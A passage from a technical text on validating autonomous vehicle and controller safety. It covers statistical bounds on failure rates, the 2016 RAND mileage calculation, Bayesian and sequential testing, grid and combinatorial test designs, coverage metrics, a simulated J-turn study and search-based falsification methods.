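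Cost can justify a few repeats as well. Loading a new map or rebuilding a physical test course may take longer than the rollout itself. If a new setting costs as much as k rollouts, the best number of repeats is:

r = √(k × E(f(1 − f)) / Var(f))

For the following car the two terms cancel, so if a new setting takes as much effort as nine rollouts, the tester should run three rollouts at each setting. If θ fully determines the outcome, E(f(1 − f)) is zero and a second rollout at the same setting gives no new information.

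### Guarantees for environments that nobody has tested

Sometimes testers cannot choose θ or even observe it. A team that flies a drone on 300 days meets 300 combinations of wind and weather without knowing the exact parameters of any of them. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2024) shows how to derive a guarantee for the next day from the days already sampled.

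One method splits the sampled environments into a training set, used to learn the policy, and a verification set, used only to test it. It runs many rollouts in each verification environment to estimate how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, with a confidence interval around every estimate. It then calculates the policy's worst possible performance within those intervals. The lowest result across all verification environments becomes the guaranteed performance level.

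Sampling more environments gives a tighter bound on how often the policy will do worse in a new environment than in the worst sampled one. Suppose for simplicity that the policy's performance in each sampled environment is known exactly. If the policy did worse than this in more than a share s of all environments, then N independent samples would all have missed that share, which happens with probability at most (1 − s)ᴺ. With 300 environments and 99% confidence, the bound s is 1 − 0.01^(1/300), or about 1.5%. Schnitzer and colleagues obtain a higher bound of 2.7% because their performance figures are estimates and a few of them could be wrong.

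In the drone example, the policy is guaranteed to reach its target without hitting an obstacle at least 71% of the time, except in a small share of environments limited by the risk bound. In a test on 1,000 fresh environments, the policy did worse than this in 0.3% of them, well within the bound. A user can also discard the worst verification environments to obtain a higher guaranteed level at a higher risk. Discarding five raises the risk bound to 5.2%, and the policy fell below the new level in 2.3% of environments.

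More rollouts in each environment make the performance estimates tighter, but only more environments can reduce the 2.7%. This limits the method's use for rare failures. Icy fog with a hard-braking lead driver makes up 0.001% of settings, so a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including it. The tester of the following car would almost certainly see no collisions and conclude that at most 1.5% of settings are worse than that, which is true but far above the actual share. By the rule of three, lowering the bound to 0.001% at 95% confidence would require about 300,000 settings.

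The guarantee also puts no limit on how badly a policy performs in the remaining environments, so the policy could fail every time in up to 2.7% of all environments. Like P_F, the guarantee depends on the distribution of conditions, so 300 days of flying in summer give no guarantee for winter.

### The mileage calculation of 2016

The same arithmetic applies to cars on public roads, with miles in place of rollouts. In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They compared the cars with human drivers in the United States in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They asked how many miles it would take to show with 95% confidence that:

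| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with 80% power | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The 275 million miles are the rule of three with a limit of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile. The 8.8 billion miles are the distance over which 96 deaths would occur at that rate, close to the 100 failures needed for a relative error of 10%. The last row adds power, the probability that the test recognises a car that really is 20% safer. With λ for the car's true rate and H for the human rate, the formula is:

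n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ))²

The 1.645 comes from the 95% confidence and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Without the 0.842, the distance falls to about 5 billion miles, but a car that is 20% safer would then fail the test half the time. Small improvements are much harder to show because the formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates. For a car that is 5% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion miles.

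They imagined a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. It would take 12.5 years to drive the 275 million miles, 400 years for the 8.8 billion and about 500 years for the 11 billion. They concluded that developers could not establish the safety of their cars by test-driving alone and would need other methods, including simulation.

In December 2025, Derek M. Jones criticized the size of the fleet on a mailing list for safety engineers, arguing that 100,000 cars driving one hour a day on 250 days a year would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. In a reply on the same list, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini (2025) pointed out that the original calculation is about whether to allow mass operation. A fleet of 100,000 cars on public roads already is mass operation, and its passengers would bear the risk while the evidence was being collected. Jones's figure is still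 relevant to a regulator deciding whether cars already in service may stay in service. The section on release decisions covers how far self-driving cars have driven since 2016.

Kalra and Paddock describe their figures as optimistic. They treat the human rate as exactly known, although one study they cite suggests that 25% of injuries and 60% of crashes may go unreported. The human rate also changes over time, and fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. But they note that a regulator might need fewer miles if it only required the car to be no more than slightly worse than a human driver.

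### What earlier evidence can add

Strigini accepts the RAND result for anyone whose only evidence is the distance driven without an accident. But he argues that nobody is in that position, because any company developing a car would take many precautions that give some confidence in its safety before it reaches the road. In 1993 he and Bev Littlewood asked how much operating experience should add to the confidence that assessors already have. In their example of an airliner that should have fewer than one accident per billion flight hours, the few hours flown before certification added almost nothing.

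In Bayesian testing, the assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible failure rate, and updates it with the test results. Choosing the prior is difficult, and when failures are rare or absent, the data do little to correct it, so an arbitrary choice can determine the conclusion. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) therefore ask the assessor for only two main numbers, an engineering goal g for the failure rate and the probability b that the system already meets it. They then use whichever prior consistent with these numbers gives the lowest confidence in the claim.

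After a test without failures, that worst case has a simple form. It puts probability b on a failure rate of exactly g and the rest on a rate just above the limit L. To reach confidence C that the rate is below L, the assessor needs this many miles or rollouts without a failure:

n ≈ ln[C(1 − b) / ((1 − C)b)] / (L − g)

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the claim that a self-driving car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers. They set the goal at one hundredth of the human rate. If the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets the goal, 69 million miles without a death are enough, a quarter of the RAND figure. If the assessor is only 10% sure, it takes 476 million.

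For the following car, suppose the limit is 0.00001 and the goal is 0.000001. With a prior confidence of 90%, the test takes about 83,000 rollouts without a collision. With 50%, it takes 327,000, slightly more than the rule of three gives, and with 10%, it takes 571,000.

The saving comes entirely from the prior. The 83,000 rollouts raise the odds in the car's favour from 9:1 to 19:1, so most of the final confidence existed before the test. The prior is also misplaced here, because the car's true P_F is five times the goal, but this does no harm because the car still meets the limit. However, a car exactly at the limit would pass the shorter test 44% of the time, compared with 5% for the test of 300,000 rollouts. If engineers claim to be 90% sure merely out of habit, the shorter test will let many unsafe cars through.

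Assessors therefore need separate evidence for the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest counting how many earlier, similarly verified systems turned out to be as safe as intended. This is feasible in simulation, where checking whether an earlier policy met a goal of 0.000001 takes about 3 million rollouts. On the road, confirming that a single earlier car met the goal of one hundredth of the human death rate would take about 27.5 billion miles without a death, so no such record can exist until cars have driven that far. Assessors would have to rely on other arguments, for example that a simple and well-verified backup system can always bring the car to a safe stop. Zhao and colleagues think that such beliefs can be defended in practice, but not necessarily for a goal as strict as the one in their example.

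Under their method, no amount of failure-free testing can support a claim stricter than the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. A single failure also greatly increases the testing required. Suppose the claim is a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles and one death occurs. With the 90% prior, the assessor then needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start. Once a death has occurred, the worst-case prior is one in which a car that meets its goal is so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the car is unsafe.

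Prior evidence may also come from a different place or season. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a car has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death and then moves to another. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous, the car needs no further driving. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs another 19 million miles, and if 80% sure, another 170 million. The 170 million exceeds the 69 million needed for a fresh start because, in a fresh start, the assessor could apply the original 90% belief directly to the new city.

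Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply that belief in both settings. In their example, a car moves from winter to summer driving, the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, they calculate that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones, and additional winter scenarios add less and less.

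### Deciding as the results come in

Unlike the fixed-length tests so far, a sequential test lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Jiang and Yang use such a test for their landing controllers, which have to land safely at least 95% of the time. They start from a uniform prior and, after every rollout, update the probability q that the controller meets this requirement. They approve the controller if q reaches 0.95, reject it if q falls to 0.05, and otherwise continue. They make no decision before rollout 30 and stop at rollout 100.

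Of the twelve controllers they tested, nine failed within 32 rollouts, one was approved and two were still undecided after 100. One of the undecided controllers landed safely in 95.7% of its rollouts. A tester who just compared that rate with the required 95% would have approved it, but q was only 0.57.

The early rejections show the main benefit of a sequential test: it spends little time on bad policies. Jiang and Yang also report that the test approved their successful controller at rollout 74, which doesn't follow from the rule as they state it. With a uniform prior and no failures, q equals 1 − 0.95^(n+1), which first reaches 0.95 at rollout 58. With one failure, q first reaches 0.95 at rollout 92.

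Checking after every rollout also gives a controller several chances to pass. A controller with a true success rate just below 95% would pass within 100 rollouts about 7.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% if the tester checked only at rollout 58. A longer test would raise the 7.8% further. Jiang and Yang acknowledge that they did not measure how often their rule approves unsafe controllers, and leave wrongful rejections to future work.

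Wrongful rejections become the bigger problem when the limit is strict. Suppose the tester of the following car uses the same rule with a limit of 0.00001. Under a uniform prior, the probability that the car meets the limit starts at 0.00001, far below the rejection threshold of 0.05. After 30 rollouts without a collision, it is still only about 0.0003, so the tester would reject every policy at the first opportunity.

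The tester could delay the first decision until about rollout 5,130, when a policy without a collision clears the threshold. Even then, a single collision in the first 35,500 rollouts would lead to rejection. The following car would be rejected this way 16% of the time, although it is twice as safe as required. A better rule would reject a policy only if it has more collisions than a policy at the limit would plausibly have. This rule would still stop the test early for a policy that collides once in 1,000 rollouts. It would not reduce the number of rollouts needed for approval, which is still about 300,000 for a policy without a collision under a uniform prior.

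## Grid tests and why failure regions are hard to find

Random sampling is slow in the car-following example because almost every rollout takes place on a dry road in clear weather. A tester who can set the conditions directly can instead run a grid test, which gives every combination of parameter values the same number of rollouts. The example has eight combinations, so ten rollouts of each make 80. The car collides in half of the rollouts with ice, fog and hard braking, so the chance that all ten end safely is one in 1,024, and the grid test has a more than 99.9% chance of finding the failure. Eighty random rollouts have a 0.04% chance, and matching the grid test would take about 1.4 million.

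The grid does so well because the failures are frequent within a setting that rarely occurs. If the car instead collided in 1% of rollouts on dry, clear roads with a normal lead driver, and never elsewhere, the grid's ten rollouts at that setting would have a 9.6% chance of including a collision. Eighty random rollouts would have a 52% chance, because about 74 of them would be at that setting.

Software researchers have long compared random testing with partition testing, which divides the possible inputs into classes and tests each class. *STADS* (2018), a paper on the statistics of software testing, recounts experiments in which the two found very similar numbers of errors. According to *PSALM* (2025), partition testing is guaranteed to detect failures at least as well as random testing only if each class receives tests in proportion to its size. The guarantee then holds however the tester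 draws the classes. It helps little with the following car, because the proportional share of icy fog with hard braking is one rollout in 100,000.

About five of the grid's 80 rollouts end in a collision. This 6% failure rate is 12,500 times P_F because the grid doesn't weight settings by how often they occur. To estimate P_F, the tester multiplies the share of failures at each setting by p(θ) and adds the results. Five collisions in the ten rollouts at the failing setting give 0.00001 × 0.5 = 0.000005, which is the correct value. An estimate from ten rollouts at that setting has a relative standard error of about 32%, and random sampling needs 2 million rollouts for the same precision.

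However, the tester doesn't know that the other seven settings are safe. Ten rollouts without a collision only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate at a setting is below 26%. Dry, clear roads with a normal lead driver make up 92% of all rollouts, so P_F could be as high as 0.24. To show that P_F is below 0.00001, the tester would have to run about 276,000 safe rollouts at that setting, nearly as many as random sampling takes in total.

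### Failures that need several conditions at once

Engineers often start from normal conditions and change one thing at a time. For the following car, that means testing ice alone, fog alone and hard braking alone. The car doesn't collide in any of these settings, so the test finds no failures, however many rollouts it includes.

A threshold found by changing one parameter can also hold only while the rest of the scene stays the same. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, measured how narrow a corridor each of seven driving systems could pass through in CARLA, an open driving simulator. One system, SimLingo, drove cleanly through 2.44 metres between street barriers and a vending machine, the narrowest of any system, but needed 3.38 metres between two parked cars, the widest of any system.

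A cheaper alternative to the full grid covers every pair of conditions. Four settings are enough for the following car:

| Road | Visibility | Lead driver |
|---|---|---|
| dry | clear | normal |
| dry | fog | brakes hard |
| icy | clear | brakes hard |
| icy | fog | normal |

Every pair of ice, fog and hard braking occurs in this test, but all three never occur together, so it can't find the failure either. A software example from Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) has the same gap. Its four test configurations cover every pair of values for operating system, processor and network protocol, but not Linux on an AMD processor with IPv6.

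Swapping "normal" and "brakes hard" in every row of the table gives another four-run design that covers every pair. This one includes icy fog with hard braking, so ten rollouts per row would find the failure 99.9% of the time. The two designs have the same pair coverage, and the tester can't know in advance which one to pick.

Mathematicians call a table of tests that includes every combination of settings for any t parameters a covering array. The savings over a full grid grow with the number of parameters. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Advanced Combinatorial Test Methods for System Reliability*, describe a factory system with 20 controls and ten settings for each. Fewer than 200 tests can cover every pair of settings, compared with 10²⁰ for the full grid. For ten yes-or-no parameters, 13 tests cover every triple, compared with 1,024 for the full grid. Finding the smallest array is NP-hard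 (*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*), so for large problems engineers usually accept a small array that may not be the smallest.

How large t should be depends on how many conditions a typical failure needs. In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and Lei discuss, a single value caused about 40% of failures and a pair of values another 30%. Combinations of up to three explained almost 90%. The other programs they cite had a similar pattern, with combinations of up to four to six parameters explaining all failures. NIST, the American standards institute where Kuhn and Kacker worked, reports on its page *Combinatorial testing* that nobody has found a failure that needs more than six parameters.

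This evidence comes from ordinary software, in which a given combination usually triggers a fault every time or never. A driving policy can pass one rollout and fail another at the same setting, so each row of the array needs several rollouts. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* also warns that covering all combinations up to a given size does not guarantee finding every defect.

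*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) nevertheless applies the method to driving, using 16 parameters, such as vehicle colours, with about 31 billion possible combinations. Only 47 tests cover all 2,562 pairs of values. But any three parameters with five values each have 125 combinations, so the 47 tests miss at least 78 of them. The other 153 of the study's 200 simulations use values drawn at random or chosen by a search.

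In *ComOpT*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2021) tested the Apollo 6 driving software on combinations of discrete conditions, excluding impossible ones. For each combination, they picked a matching road at random and placed the other vehicles within the permitted ranges. Among other problems, the software could not complete some simple right turns, so it can be worth testing ordinary combinations before looking for unusual ones.

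### Ten parameters at five levels

Ten parameters with five levels each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At one second per rollout, running each combination once takes 113 days on one machine, and running each ten times takes about three years. Each additional five-level parameter multiplies the total by five. Karunakaran, Worrall and Nebot (2020) call this the parameter space explosion in *Efficient falsification approach for autonomous vehicle validation*.

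If only three of the ten parameters affect safety, most of that effort is repetition, because the grid runs each of their 125 combinations 78,125 times. The grid also leaves large gaps between levels. If the friction levels are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, no rollout has a friction between 0.3 and 0.5. A car that failed only between 0.35 and 0.45, perhaps because its braking software changes mode there, would pass all 9.8 million tests. Repeating the grid would not help, because every rollout would use the same five friction values.

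*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes a trade-off between a fine grid, which takes more tests, and a coarse one, which relies on the assumption that behaviour changes smoothly between grid points. That assumption is weakest where a tyre begins to slide or a controller switches actions, and failures are also likely to begin there.

Space-filling designs spread the tests without reusing the same few values of each parameter. For 1,000 rollouts, a Latin hypercube divides the range of every parameter into 1,000 slices and uses each slice once. If friction ranges from 0 to 1, about 100 of those rollouts fall between 0.35 and 0.45. Sobol sampling uses a fixed sequence in which later points fill the gaps left by earlier ones. *Surrogate-based optimisation of process systems to recover resources from wastewater* (2023) compares 64 points placed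 in different ways. Random points cover the space least evenly, followed by a Latin hypercube, Sobol points and a grid. Although the grid is the most even, it tests fewer values of each parameter. With two parameters, a 64-point grid tests eight values of each, while a Latin hypercube tests 64.

Testers can also choose the points one by one. In the first version of adaptive random testing, the tester draws several random candidates and runs the one farthest from all earlier tests. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) explains that failure-causing inputs tend to form continuous regions. A point far from every safe test is therefore more likely to fail than a point next to one.

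Even a perfect spread of tests has a limited benefit. If a failure region fills a share v of the space and each test is equally likely to land anywhere in the space, an average of n × v out of n tests land in the region. The chance of at least one hit cannot exceed that average, so a 95% chance takes at least 0.95/v tests, compared with about 3/v for uniform random sampling. For a region that fills 0.001% of the space, a perfect spread would still need at least 95,000 tests, compared with about 300,000 random ones.

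Failure regions also shrink very quickly as a share of the parameter space when parameters are added. If a policy fails only when every parameter is in the upper half of its range, the failure region fills half of the space with one parameter, but less than 0.1% with ten.

### Slanted and scattered regions

Huang and colleagues describe three common shapes of failure region in software: blocks, strips and isolated points. Earlier studies encountered blocks and strips more often than points. A diagonal strip is hard to describe one parameter at a time. For example, by the braking formula given earlier, a car that starts braking 50 metres before a stationary obstacle needs a friction coefficient of at least 0.10 at 10 m/s, 0.41 at 20 m/s and 0.92 at 30 m/s. A report that called the car safe above a friction coefficient of 0.41 would be wrong for speeds above 20 m/s.

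A policy can also have several separate failure regions, and finding one does not show where the others are. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) gives the example of a controller that balances a pendulum upright and can fail under a steady push to the left or to the right. On this and similar problems, two established search methods scored below 0.5 on coverage, partly because they tended to concentrate on one type of failure.

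Some parameters, such as the type of obstacle, have no natural order, so a tester cannot try a value between two others or move towards a worse one. Bulat and colleagues placed fourteen objects at the roadside, one at a time, with about eight metres of free road beside each. One driving system, TFv6, passed twelve of them in every run. It refused to pass the other two, a vending machine and a plastic chair, in two out of three runs each. Although these refusals were not collisions, tests with traffic cones or waste bins would not have predicted them.

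Pass/fail results also don't show where to look next. If 10,000 rollouts all end safely, they all get the same score. The section on searching for failures covers methods that use a safety margin to guide the search.

### What a coverage score measures

A coverage score measures how much of the parameter space the tests have reached, but its meaning depends on what it counts. The Scenario Coverage Index in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) divides each parameter's range into bins, calculates the share of bins that the tests include, and averages these shares, with more weight on parameters that matter more for collisions. Because such an index scores each parameter separately, tests of the following car can reach 100% with two rollouts that are always safe, one on a dry road in fog with hard braking and one on an icy road in clear weather with a normal lead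 driver.

*WM-Cov* (2026) therefore combines coverage of single values with coverage of pairs, because driving failures often come from an interaction between the context and the vehicles' behaviour. This measure is stricter, but the four-run table above would still score 100% on both parts. For continuous parameters, *Paracosm* (2019) uses dispersion, which measures the largest empty space that the tests leave. Low dispersion rules out large failure regions that no test has entered, at least if the policy always fails inside them. It does not rule out regions smaller than the gaps between tests.

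None of these scores depends on whether the tests passed, so a car that crashed in every test would have the same coverage as one that never crashed. The scores also leave out p(θ), unless the tester builds it into the weights. Li and colleagues consider it essential that tests used to estimate risk represent real situations, but a test that covers every combination equally does not represent them. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) similarly warns that uniform coverage can put effort in the wrong places.

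There is also no agreed target for coverage. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) requires that 100% be achievable in practice, which some earlier metrics did not allow. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) still lists choosing a meaningful level of coverage as an open problem. A low score is useful for identifying untested conditions, but a high score is much weaker evidence, especially if developers have used the same fixed tests to tune the policy.

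### A grid test of a stunt manoeuvre

Chandra Shekar, Arab and Yi (2026), in *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers*, met many of these difficulties in a single experiment. They tested a policy for the J-turn, in which a car drives backwards, spins through 180° and continues forwards in the same direction of travel. The policy, called G-Maneuver, sets a schedule of five phases. Two thresholds matter most: the reverse speed at which the car starts to steer, and the change of heading at which it begins to counter-steer. The grid has six parameters:

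| Parameter | Levels |
|---|---|
| Weather, with road friction | clear (0.9), cloudy (0.9), fog (0.85), rain (0.6) |
| Wait before the manoeuvre | 0.5, 2.5, 4.5, 6.5 s |
| Reverse-speed threshold | 6, 10, 14, 18 m/s |
| Heading threshold | 75°, 90°, 105° |
| Time of day | day, night |
| Running time after the manoeuvre | 0, 5, 10 s |

That makes 1,152 combinations, and the team ran each one once in CARLA, without obstacles or other vehicles. To pass, the car had to turn 180°, give or take 10°, while the controller was active. It also had to be barely rotating or sliding in the last half second, so that normal driving could resume.

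Earlier work reported a success rate of 90.11% on dry asphalt from one starting state. In the grid, 215 trials completed the turn and 195 of these were also stable at the end, so 16.9% of all trials were accepted. Most of the failures (666) turned too little, and 271 turned too far.

The 16.9% depends heavily on the choice of levels. Half of the twelve threshold combinations had no passing trials, and both thresholds belong to the policy rather than the environment. None of the 288 trials with the shortest wait, 0.5 seconds, passed either. Chandra Shekar and colleagues think the car was probably still settling on its suspension after the simulator placed it on the road. In the best threshold combination, 54 of 96 trials (56%) passed, or 54 of 72 (75%) if the shortest wait is excluded.

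Neither 16.9% nor 75% is the probability of success in use. Fog makes up a quarter of the grid's trials but occurs 5% of the time in the car example. To calculate that probability, the testers would need to fix the thresholds at the values the policy will use and weight each weather condition and starting state by how often it occurs.

#### Interactions and a confounded result

The best heading threshold depends on the speed threshold. At a reverse speed of 10 m/s, all three heading thresholds had acceptance rates between 37.5% and 56.2%, and switching to counter-steering later helped. At 6 m/s, only the earliest switch worked, with an acceptance rate of 43.8%. An engineer who chose the heading threshold at 10 m/s and kept it at 6 m/s could therefore turn a working policy into one that never completes the manoeuvre.

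The weather results are harder to interpret. The test accepted 22.6% of trials in rain, 20.1% each in clear and cloudy weather, and only 4.9% in fog. Low friction can't explain the result for fog, because rain had less friction and a much higher acceptance rate. But the car was rolling at 0.49 m/s at the start of the fog trials, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of fog from that of the starting speed. A grid separates the effects of the parameters it varies only if no hidden difference changes along with them. Rerunning the fog trials from a standstill would help separate the two effects.

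*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) uses a common shortcut, building small test sets from covering arrays and extreme values. It recommends respecting known orderings, such as lower friction never being less demanding. In the J-turn grid, however, results were no worse in rain than in clear weather. The difference was only about seven trials out of 288, so it doesn't show that rain helps either. A tester who ran only the lowest friction would have missed the poor results in fog.

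The team included time of day and running time after the manoeuvre to check the test itself, since neither should affect the result. The acceptance rate differed by only 0.2 percentage points between day and night, and by at most 0.5 points among the three running times. In effect, the grid ran 192 physical settings six times each. Since 195 is not a multiple of six, at least one setting must have both passed and failed. Bulat and colleagues found a more drastic case in CARLA, where repeated runs of one scenario with the same random seed gave driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical up to a collision and then diverged. One rollout per grid point is therefore only a sample of f(θ), even with a fixed seed.

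#### Two criteria, two conclusions

The simulator's test software scored trials separately, passing any with a turn within 25° of 180° and no collision warning. It measured the heading over the whole run, including after the controller had handed back control. It passed 156 trials, but only 80 of them also passed the stricter test. Of the other 76, 64 had not completed the turn while the controller was active, and 12 were still rotating or sliding at the end.

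It also rejected 115 trials that the stricter test accepted. In 73 of these, the only reason was a collision warning that the simulator raised while resetting the scene. In the other 42, the heading drifted after the manoeuvre had ended. The two criteria disagreed on 191 trials, although their overall pass rates were similar (13.5% and 16.9%).

The built-in score and the stricter test differed most on where the policy works. The highest built-in score, a 54.2% success rate, was at a reverse speed of 18 m/s and a heading threshold of 105°. Under the stricter test, no trial at that setting completed the turn, making it one of the worst in the grid. The car typically stopped turning at about 158° and reached 180° only by coasting afterwards.

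#### Searching the grid with fewer trials

Chandra Shekar and colleagues also tested whether an adaptive search could replace the full grid. The search starts with 128 corner points, which combine the extreme values of each parameter under every type of weather. Where one point passes and another along the same edge fails, it repeatedly tests the midpoint between passing and failing points until it locates the boundary, which took 60 trials. It then tests 32 points near the middle, followed by the neighbours of every accepted point, which took another 411 trials.

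In total, the search used 631 trials, 54.8% of the grid, and found 181 of the 195 accepted points. A random choice of 631 points would find about 107. The 14 accepted points that the search missed were in two small, isolated groups, both with a heading threshold of 75°, one at a reverse speed of 14 m/s and the other at 18 m/s. The search tested 36 points with one of these combinations of threshold and speed and 32 with the other, and all of them failed.

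Random sampling would almost certainly have found the larger island, which had 12 accepted points. Missing an island matters more when a policy is mostly safe, because the islands are then failures. A search that starts at the corners and follows the boundaries it finds could miss them in the same way.

The Scenario Coverage Index was 100% despite the missed islands. Four well-chosen trials would have been enough for that score, because no parameter has more than four levels. The search found 92.8% of the boundary, which is a more informative measure, but the team could calculate it only because they had also run the full grid. It would have been simpler to drop the two parameters that only checked the test setup and run all 192 remaining settings, which is less than a third of the number of trials the search used.

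#### Two trials with a real car

The team then performed two J-turns with a Mini Cooper S in an open car park, at a low reverse speed at which the simulation predicted the turn could succeed. The heading changed by 179.3° in one and 170.7° in the other, both within the 10° tolerance.

| Measurement | Real trials | Average of accepted simulated trials |
|---|---|---|
| Heading change | 179.3°, 170.7° | 181.6° |
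| Peak yaw rate | 40.0°/s, 127.8°/s | 150.0°/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 1.55, 4.88 m/s² | 17.03 m/s² |
| Peak roll | 2.63°, 1.94° | 0.246° |

The heading change matched well. So did the peak sideslip (the angle between where the car points and where it is going), which was 87.6° in reality and about 85° in a separate set of simulated runs. But the simulated car accelerated sideways far more than the real one and rolled only about a tenth as much, even though more sideways acceleration makes a physical car roll more. Chandra Shekar and colleagues suspect that the simulated suspension is too stiff.

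They also count yaw rate, the speed of rotation, as a match once it is adjusted for the car's speed. The evidence for this is thin. The real car reached 5.6 m/s, while the simulated car reached 12.8 m/s with a peak yaw rate of 208°/s in the same separate set of runs. Peak yaw rate divided by peak speed is about 7 and 23 degrees per metre in the real trials and 16 in the simulation.

Two successes are also compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate as low as 22%. The team ran both trials where the simulation predicted success, so it did not test whether the real car would fail where the simulated one did.

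## Searching for failures

A grid test runs as many rollouts at a setting far from any failure as at a setting close to one. A search algorithm uses the results so far to choose the next rollout. It can find failures that random sampling would almost never produce, but it does not measure how often they occur.

### How a safety margin gives direction

Suppose the tester of the following car records the smallest gap between the bumpers in each rollout. The gap is 25 metres in normal conditions, 22 in fog, 18 on ice and 12 when the lead driver brakes hard. All four rollouts are safe, but hard braking leaves the smallest gap, so the tester continues from there. Adding fog shortens the gap to 9 metres, and adding ice instead shortens it to 4. The tester then combines hard braking, ice and fog, and half of the rollouts end in a collision. If the first rollout under these conditions ends safely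 with a gap of one metre, the tester has good reason to repeat it.

This search visits seven settings, only one fewer than the full grid. The saving is much larger in the earlier example, where a lead car has three choices at each of 20 steps, giving about 3.5 billion possible sequences. Suppose only one sequence causes a collision, and each step that matches it shortens the smallest gap by a metre. The tester can start with any sequence, try the two alternatives at each step in turn and keep whichever choice gives the smallest gap. This finds the collision in at most 41 rollouts, whereas a search using only pass/fail results would need 1.7 billion on average.

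The survey by Corso and colleagues writes falsification as a minimisation problem:

find the x that minimises c(x)

Here the tester controls x, which is either a setting θ or a sequence of disturbances, and c(x) is the safety margin of the resulting rollout. For the following car, any x with c(x) = 0 is a failure.

Engineers can write more complicated requirements in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the gap always stays above zero" or "the car reaches its goal within 100 seconds". A program then calculates the requirement's robustness, a number that is positive if the rollout satisfies the requirement and negative if the rollout violates it. If a requirement has several parts that must all hold, its robustness is the lowest value among the parts. This can mislead a search when the parts have different units. A rollout that stays 200 revolutions per minute below an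 engine limit and 5 km/h below a speed limit has a robustness of 5, so the search responds only to the road speed. Rescaling the signals helps, but the tester has to know their ranges.

### Black-box optimisation

A black-box optimiser works only with x and c(x). The simplest kind changes x a little, runs a rollout and keeps the change if the margin shrinks, but it can get stuck. Suppose the gap shrinks as fog thickens, until the driving software switches to a slower mode and the gap grows again. In still thicker fog, the camera loses the lead car and the car crashes. A search that accepts only smaller margins stops at the fog density where the software switches modes and never finds the crash.

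Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a worse result. It always accepts a smaller margin, and accepts a larger one with probability

e^(−β × (new margin − old margin))

If β is 1 per metre, the search accepts a margin that is one metre worse 37% of the time and one that is five metres worse 0.7% of the time. Raising β during the search makes it explore widely at first and settle later. Evolutionary algorithms keep a population of settings, combine those with the smallest margins and change some of the results at random. Other methods use one algorithm to find promising regions and another to search within them.

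These optimisers don't need access to the simulator's internal state, which a supplier may want to keep private. Their main weakness, according to Corso and colleagues, is that the number of possible disturbance sequences grows exponentially with the length of the rollout. Path-planning methods can reduce this problem by saving the simulator's state partway through a rollout and branching from there, but many simulators cannot restore a saved state exactly.

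### Adaptive stress testing

A black-box optimiser treats a 200-step rollout as one long list of numbers, whereas adaptive stress testing uses the order of the steps. The tester adds an adversary that chooses the disturbance at each step, such as an error in a sensor reading or a change in the lead car's speed. The tester then trains the adversary with reinforcement learning to cause failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then developing.

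They look for the most likely failure because some failure is almost always possible. An oncoming car can swerve into the tested car's lane at the last moment, and no driving policy could prevent the crash. The adversary therefore earns more for failures that it reaches through likely disturbances. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, use this reward:

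| Moment | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step before the end | log p(a) |
| End of the rollout, with a collision | 0 |
| End of the rollout, without a collision | −α − c × d_min |

In the table, p(a) is the probability of the disturbance a, d_min is the smallest distance to the nearest vehicle during the rollout, and α and c are constants that the tester chooses. If the disturbances are independent, adding log p(a) over all steps gives the log probability of the whole sequence.

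For example, suppose the lead car brakes hard at any given step with probability 0.02 and otherwise drives normally. Over 20 steps, a collision that takes three hard-braking steps has a total reward of −12.1, and one that takes six has −23.8. Training favors the first, which is about 118,000 times as likely. If the lead car never brakes hard, the total is only −0.4 before the final penalty for ending without a collision. Unless that penalty is greater than about 11.7, the adversary gets a higher reward by never braking hard than by causing a crash.

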